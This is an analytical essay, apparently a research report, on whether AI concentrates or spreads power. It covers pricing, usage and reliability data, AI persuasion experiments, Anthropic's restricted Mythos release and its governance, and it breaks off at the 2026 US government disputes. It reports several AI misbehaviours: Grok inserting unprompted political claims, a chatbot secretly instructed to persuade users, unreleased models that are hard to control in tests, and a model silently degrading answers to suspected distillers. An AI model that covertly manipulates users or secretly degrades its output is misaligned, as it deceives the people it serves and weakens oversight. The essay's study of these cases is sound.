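High development costs could keep the number of companies making models small. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop. A company with 100 million paying customers recovers that with $10 from each, while a rival with 5 million customers needs $200. The larger company can charge a price that covers its own costs but leaves its rival losing money. Open weights weaken this advantage because a host can download a finished model without paying any of the development cost, though someone still has to pay to develop the next one.

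The OECD describes several other ways an early lead could become lasting, drawing on economists including Korinek and Vipra (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2025) and Hagiu and Wright (*Artificial intelligence and competition policy*, 2025). One is feedback from users. A popular product shows its maker more of what people want and where the model fails, which helps the maker improve it and attract more users. The rapid changes on Vercel's gateway suggest that this advantage has not been decisive so far, but they are weak evidence because Google gets most of its feedback from its own products, and losing customers on one gateway hardly affects that.

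Vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the supply chain, may matter more. A company that sells office software, rents out cloud computing and makes its own model can add the model to the software at no extra charge. A rival's model then has to be good enough that customers will pay for it when they already have one, and the rival may also be renting its chips from the same company. A price index would count the free model as a gain for buyers. The OECD warns that such bundling can make a market harder for new competitors to enter even while prices fall. It adds that worries about security could push customers towards companies that sell the model and its protection together.

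A company can also give its best model only to chosen partners, who then have a lead over their own competitors. The OECD cites Anthropic's Mythos models as the latest example.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the OECD points out that they have eroded competition before, in search engines and social media. For AI models, they are still mostly forecasts. In July 2026, Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of everyone else's on Vercel's gateway, yet Anthropic still received most of the spending. Lock-in is a poor explanation, because customers there could easily switch to another company. They more likely thought the models were worth the price, in which case Anthropic can keep its premium only until another company matches its models. Lock-in is more likely in long company contracts and bundled software, which the gateway figures don't cover.

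Competition authorities have to act before they can be sure which of these descriptions is right. The OECD warns that they may hamper innovation if they intervene early, but that a few companies may already be entrenched if they wait. It recommends monitoring the market, making it easier to switch between systems, and examining acquisitions and partnerships that could lock customers in.

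## A billion users and what their use shows

Most people use AI through a chatbot, without comparing models on a service like OpenRouter, and most of them don't pay for it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Neither side disputes that AI has reached this many people. Those who think AI spreads power see a technology that reached ordinary people unusually early, while those who think it concentrates power see one company that can reach about a seventh of humanity directly.

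### Access, regular use and reorganised work

A weekly user is anyone who opens ChatGPT at least once in a week, so the total includes people who ask for a single recipe as well as programmers who work with it all day. Subscriptions are a better sign of regular use, and only about one in twelve weekly users subscribes.

Subscriptions are growing faster than the audience, though the gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. Those subscribers were all individuals, whereas the December total includes business plans. A Chinese news item, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, adds that OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February. If the December total counts them the same way, subscriptions rose roughly 70%, from about 59 million to 100 million, while weekly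 users rose by a third.

OpenAI also reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send about 50% more messages a day and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). Some of this increase may come from light users quitting, which would raise the average even if those who stayed didn't change their habits.

The evidence on firms is similar. In July 2026 OpenAI said its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, though adoption was growing rapidly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that more than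 half of the firms had invested in AI, while many smaller ones were only beginning to. These findings are compatible because a firm can buy AI tools long before its staff use them much.

Reorganised work is the hardest of the three to observe. If many firms had redesigned their operations around AI, productivity should have risen. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that signs of an increase were visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found small effects, and thought that the recent rise in American productivity growth came mostly from causes that predate generative AI.

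Others attribute more of that rise to AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a Stanford scholar's view that firms are entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, productivity stalls while firms spend time and money learning to use a technology, and then climbs. One test is whether the industries that adopted the most AI gained the most. Syverson (2026) compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth with its AI adoption in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, and called the results "mixed". Those results give little support to the claim that the harvest phase has begun, though they don't rule out a J-curve, since productivity could still be stalled in the industries that adopted the most AI.

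In his article, Furman also estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and that the building and the accompanying stock market boom together had raised it by about 0.6%. These figures don't measure how well people use AI, and would be the same if the finished data centers stood idle. Furman calculated them by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom. Spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to American output.

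### Why the diffusion camp is not surprised

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch in November 2022. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives Facebook's time as eight and a half years, while CTV News gives six. The difference probably comes from the starting date, since Facebook launched in 2004 but opened to the general public only in 2006. ChatGPT was faster by either count, although it had the advantage of users who already owned phones and computers.

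A billion users and a barely visible effect on productivity are what the diffusion camp would expect from the history of electricity. The public got the technology before large organisations had worked out how to profit from it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the reorganisation of work had not really started, even in software engineering, where adoption has been especially quick. He estimated that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would finish the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

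If the largest gains come from reorganising work, and hardly anyone has done it, then the companies that make the models have no great lead in securing those gains. A hospital or a shipping firm may be better placed than OpenAI to work out how its own work should change. This is the diffusion camp's best argument from the usage figures. Its weakness is that the firm and its model supplier both have a claim on the gains, and the figures don't show how they will divide them.

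### More capable, but not much more reliable

Organisations may also be slow because AI agents are hard to trust with work that nobody checks. Narayanan suggested that people who have tried to use AI without much success may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. In Anthropic's global study of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

To measure reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. The team used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests how well a general assistant can browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only 26 of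 its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks every time, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use it. Two agents can both have 70% accuracy. If one always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the others, its owner can give it only the work it does well. If the other has a 70% chance of success on every task, someone has to check everything it does. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The consistent agent scores 1 overall,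 and over many attempts the inconsistent one scores 0.4², or 0.16. With only five attempts, luck would raise the inconsistent agent's expected score to about 0.33, so the test is a little lenient.

This is one of twelve measures, which also include whether an agent handles reworded instructions and whether it can detect when it has probably failed. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because including it in the average could obscure rare disasters.

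According to Narayanan's summary, accuracy rose sharply over about 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. There were moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better at judging how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. But they still often failed at tasks they had just completed, and many had trouble when the same request was worded differently.

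The overall score rose only slightly, partly because most models already coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, so the two ninths of the score that measure these could hardly improve. Consistency is the more telling result because it had plenty of room to improve and barely did. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models of December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor both belong to the team, so the study is not an independent test of their theory, although other researchers can repeat it.

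The finding helps explain why use is wide but shallow. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. The finding also partly eases Forethought's fear that AI will replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers need, because machines that fail unpredictably are poor replacements. But a ruler who wants to intimidate a population might accept an error rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital, where it could mean wrongly refusing one patient in ten.

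### What wide use gives the makers

People who argue that AI concentrates power can accept all the usage figures, because none of them measures control over the models. Most firms have little more control than individual users do. In an article for RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, Baslandze and colleagues write that most firms adopting AI rent it from "upstream providers" and build up little of their own.

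Open-weight models offer an alternative, but few people use them. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used an open model. Data from Ramp, which handles business spending, showed similarly low use among firms. The rapid growth of open models on OpenRouter and Vercel had therefore not reached most users. Carollo and colleagues think this growth may be an early sign of a broader shift, because customers of those services tend to be sophisticated and use a lot of AI.

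Dependence on an AI provider grows with use, as with the hospitals that relied on one foreign company's model. Most of it is still mild because today's use is shallow. The diffusion camp expects the big gains to come from reorganisation, but that would also make it harder to leave a provider, especially for a firm that no longer employs the people who used to do the work. Firms could limit this dependence by designing their new systems to work with several models.

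An AI company could also influence what its users believe. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was easy to notice, but a company might influence users more subtly. OpenAI already sells advertising in ChatGPT, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* promotes the chatbot to advertisers as a place "where decisions take shape". Selling an advertisement is different from secretly altering an answer, but both depend on access to people who are making up their minds. Two studies from 2026 tested how much influence that access could give.

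### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

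The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
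|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had misled them.

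AI was also better than people at persuading participants to donate money. In the last experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, though giving a few pence to a children's charity is at most a mild case of acting against one's interests.

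Hackenburg and colleagues describe how this ability could concentrate power even if everyone could use it. The makers decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could favour one of two campaigns with equal access. Rich organisations could also use the best models to replace their human campaigners. The researchers also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals, a possibility that fits the diffusion camp's view.

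The experiments measured the effects of a sustained conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, on people who had agreed to it. They did not estimate how often such conversations would happen in ordinary life. The effects also faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

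### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to find out what one could do in everyday use. It ran on DeepSeek and Claude models and offered web search, voice and most of the other features of a commercial product. The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

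One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight-week covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on the ballot measure alone, the covert effect could have been zero.

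The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered it. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise basic income encountered its arguments more than twice as often, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

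The comparison between 1 point and 21 somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured that conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure but less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Timing therefore probably explains some of the difference but not most of it. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that much of the 21-point shift would also disappear within months.

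This experiment gives the diffusion camp good evidence that a company doesn't control what its users think just by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. The experiment couldn't show whether they would have left, because the researchers were paying them to stay. Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

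Several worries about AI concentrating power remain. Velez and colleagues tested one restrained instruction on one issue, basic income. A determined company could train its model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources, and people might trust a chatbot they had relied on for years more than one they had used for a month. On the other hand, people's minds should be easy to change on basic income, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

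Even a 1-point effect could matter if it were real and one company reached enough voters. Suppose half the voters in a referendum use the same chatbot and it moves 1% of them from one side to the other. Each side's share of the vote changes by half a point, enough to turn a defeat by 50.4% to 49.6% into a narrow win. Few elections are that close, and the company would need to avoid detection for the whole campaign.

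The 21-point figure would become more relevant if people regularly asked chatbots how to vote, because users would then start the conversations that the covert chatbot had difficulty starting. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a recommendation in about 0.01%.

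## Claude Mythos and the models kept from the public

The evidence on prices and use comes from models that anyone can buy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale because the model was so good at hacking. The camps agree on what happened next but disagree about whether holding models back gives a few companies lasting power or only delays the spread of AI by some months.

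### From fifty organisations to general sale

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, named eleven partners that would get Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. This was a restricted release, in which a company gives a model only to organisations it has chosen. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon and wanted defenders to have them first.

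On June 2 Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

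A week later Anthropic decided that its safeguards were strong enough, and launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Mythos 5, available only to approved organisations, was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training a rival model on its answers). An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

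Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), noted that Anthropic had released a public version less than three months after finding no safeguards sufficient; the gap was nine weeks. A US export order then forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily. In October Anthropic replaced the invitation-only arrangement with one in which security teams can apply for three tiers of access to its strongest hacking tools.

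### How big the jump was

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs the public evidence and distinguishes two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw against the program.

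To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, so OpenAI was behind by roughly 4 months of ordinary progress. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

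The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on one simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that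 other AI tools had already checked. Epoch concluded that the model was probably about as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. Its clearer advantages over them were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

### Stronger models inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

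The sources are anonymous, and people who take their fears to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But there is public evidence that stronger models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results don't show how far ahead the internal models are in other kinds of work, or when the public will get something similar.

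Neither company told Mills that it would keep its best models to itself. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The record supports that second point. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. An unreleased model can harm outsiders if its maker loses control of it during a test.

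### How close this comes to exclusive access

People who expect AI to concentrate power can read these events as an early version of the exclusive access that Forethought lists as a risk factor for a coup. One company had the best hacking tool in the world and decided alone who could use it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own much of the world's compute, were among the first to get it. By June, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in 500 of them had access.

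The list of partners looks less sinister given that billions of people use software from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Repairing that software protects many people who will never use Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners added in June, an attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people. Forethought's scenario also requires a lead in much more than hacking, and Glasswing let dozens of competing companies see closely what the model could do.

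Internal models come closer to what Forethought fears, because only the maker's staff can use them or see how others use them. Comparisons of public models also understate the leaders' advantage, because they leave internal models out. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months and open-weight models lag by four months, so the best public model can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as the best open one can. If the leading company also has an internal model three months ahead of its public one, the full gap is seven months and the ratio rises to 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.8. The three months are an illustration, since nobody outside the companies knows the real figure.

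Keeping models internal could also widen that gap, because followers can't distil a model they have no access to. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping the most advanced models inside the companies and selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers could then buy the results but not access to the model itself, and rivals would have much less to copy.

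The diffusion camp can reply that companies can't easily afford to withhold their best models for long. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within a year. A company with bills like these has a strong reason to sell its best work. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but the same commercial pressure should partly reassure anyone whose main fear is exclusive access. It is less reassuring if an internal model can earn more than a public one, for example by designing drugs or speeding up the company's own research.

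### Kapoor's comparison with older bug-finding tools

Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, set out the diffusion camp's response in a May 2026 essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. Programs that find software flaws automatically have existed for years. Some feed a program strange inputs until it crashes, and others work through the paths its code can take. Kapoor calls them "superhuman" because no person could search on that scale. Anyone can download them for free. They became core tools for defenders, although they could have greatly helped attackers. Defenders paid for much of their development and had the advantage of knowing their own systems from the inside.

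Kapoor accepts that such transitions can be painful. In the internet's early years, teenagers knocked leading shopping sites and search engines offline. He also concedes that his theory of slow adoption doesn't apply to attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. He expects schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. He calls efforts like Project Glasswing "important but insufficient on their own".

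He objects mainly that restriction gives defenders too little time. If rivals and open models are only months behind, defenders should use those months to strengthen every weak system, for instance by rewarding people who find flaws in hospitals' software as well as in technology companies' products. A government that tried to stop the spread permanently would need to control open-weight releases, then public access to capable closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

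The comparison with older tools fits Mythos's ability to find flaws much better than its ability to exploit them. Those tools mostly find flaws, and Epoch is unsure that Mythos was a large advance in doing so. The clear advance was in exploiting flaws, which used to require scarce human experts. That skill helps defenders too, since a working attack proves that a flaw is real and worth repairing. But defenders benefit only after they have repaired the software, and Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. If attackers had the same model before the repairs were made, they could gain more from it than defenders. Epoch thought that if the model were widely available, repairs would probably have to be much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

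Kapoor's claim about timing has held up better. GPT-5.5 was on public sale and had much of the same ability, though Mythos Preview was clearly stronger. Anthropic itself forecast that rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months. By October, open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking skills. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview too, the defenders' head start would have ended in October or November 2026. The lag might be longer for an unusually large jump in ability, but even Anthropic never suggested that restricting the model would work for years.

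### Konwinski's "permissioned frontier"

Kapoor's essay is mostly about governments that restrict AI. Konwinski makes a similar complaint about AI companies. In July 2026 he warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only if a few people at a few private companies allow it. He had just held a meeting of researchers in San Francisco. Heath (2026) reported in *The AI frontier is closing* that the discussion there centred on how a few closed companies were accumulating talent, compute and data, and that Konwinski told the researchers that the frontier "closes through a series of decisions".

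Konwinski's example is a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. He argues that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make. The safeguards in Fable 5 show why it matters who decides. Anthropic promises to tell users whenever the weaker model answers, but the same mechanism that blocks hackers also blocks people who want to copy Fable's abilities. Anthropic says this is for safety, because a copy could circulate without safeguards. The rule also protects Anthropic's lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counts.

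Konwinski argues that restriction can also make AI less safe. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge accepted ideas, and he wants more researchers to be able to do the same for AI. This is the strongest part of his essay, because someone who studies how an AI model might help attackers needs abilities that Fable 5 doesn't offer and has to ask Anthropic for them.

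Konwinski also compares AI with the internet, which stayed open because people such as Tim Berners-Lee chose to design it that way. That comparison is weaker because anyone could adopt the web's rules at almost no cost, whereas he himself says that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars once everything is included. Opening the web also didn't give each user the abilities of a skilled hacker.

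The main reply to Konwinski is that unrestricted release would arm attackers, and would do so permanently if the weights were public. This is a good argument against publishing a model like Mythos in April 2026, when thousands of the flaws it had found still needed repair. But Konwinski's proposed research commons would give scientists from many institutions shared access to leading models and compute. That is compatible with keeping some abilities from the general public, though it would change who sets the limits. Anthropic suggested something similar in April, when it wrote that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work on this scale, but it still runs the three tiers of access it introduced in October.

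### Who decides at Anthropic

If a company decides who can use the most capable AI, it matters who controls the company. Anthropic described how it is controlled in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public in November. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
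| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

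According to Zinner, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, in which the founders have a 50.1% majority, elects the other three. The trust has held its rights since February 2026, so it already chose most of the board when Anthropic restricted Mythos. The founders received their special share only with the public offering.

Anthropic warns in the filing that buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company and have no general votes either, though their supplier contracts give them rights that could matter in a dispute. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but even a founder who gave away 98% would keep a say over the special share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

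The trust is meant to be the independent check. Its members can't profit from the company, and they choose their own successors. In October they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. The trust doesn't decide which models to release, though. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust picks most of the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to build and release Claude. The trust could replace directors over a reckless release, but probably only after it had happened.

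Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust is a weaker check than it looks. He reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Seven founders and four trustees choose the whole board, and no voter, customer or ordinary shareholder can remove any of them. Those who expect AI to concentrate power see this as a very small group to hold so much authority over a technology that may reshape society. Konwinski, writing before the filing, called many leaders of AI companies thoughtful and serious, but added that "good intentions are not a governance system".

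The diffusion camp replies that founder control is common, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares, and that it matters less if rivals can match a company's models within months. The camp also argues that the structure keeps Amazon and Google, which own many of the chips Anthropic uses, from controlling Anthropic through their shares, so it spreads power among large companies while concentrating it within Anthropic.

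The rules do limit any single founder. A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the special share, and if they can't, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. These limits should make it harder for one chief executive to take over the company, one of the routes Forethought worries about. But they cover only electing directors and passing resolutions. The company's internal access controls determine who may run an unreleased model, for what purpose and with whose knowledge. Those controls would matter more than the share classes if Anthropic kept its best models for itself.

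## The US government's two disputes with Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's founders and trustees are subject to the US government, which used its power over the company twice in 2026. In February it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its Claude models without limits. In June it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, three days after their launch. Some people think these disputes show that the government can cut off a leading AI model, and others think they show that a company tried to veto military policy. Either would be a warning about concentrated power. People who think AI spreads power can answer that neither side got everything it wanted.

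### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government and Anthropic agreed on most of the facts of what followed. By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon was using a special version called Claude Gov. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision.

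That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not written the existing surveillance laws with AI in mind. For example, an analyst who may lawfully read public posts can follow a few dozen people, but a model could follow millions under the same law.

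Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

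Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects.

That ban on contractors was the most costly part of the punishment. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. The government's leverage came mainly from its ability to make thousands of other companies choose between Anthropic and the military.

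### How quickly others took Anthropic's place

Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility. After its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure from inside and outside the company, OpenAI added limits on surveillance like the ones Anthropic had wanted. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

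Civilian agencies complied with Trump's order just as fast. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed the company's models by the end of the following week.

The government still wanted Anthropic's products. In *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, Ticong (2026) relayed a CBS News report that, after Trump's order, the military had used Claude in operations connected with the war in Iran. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his negotiator Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Michael had just written the memorandum in which he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Claude Mythos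 in April.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the later law, so Anthropic had to sue in two places on March 9.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
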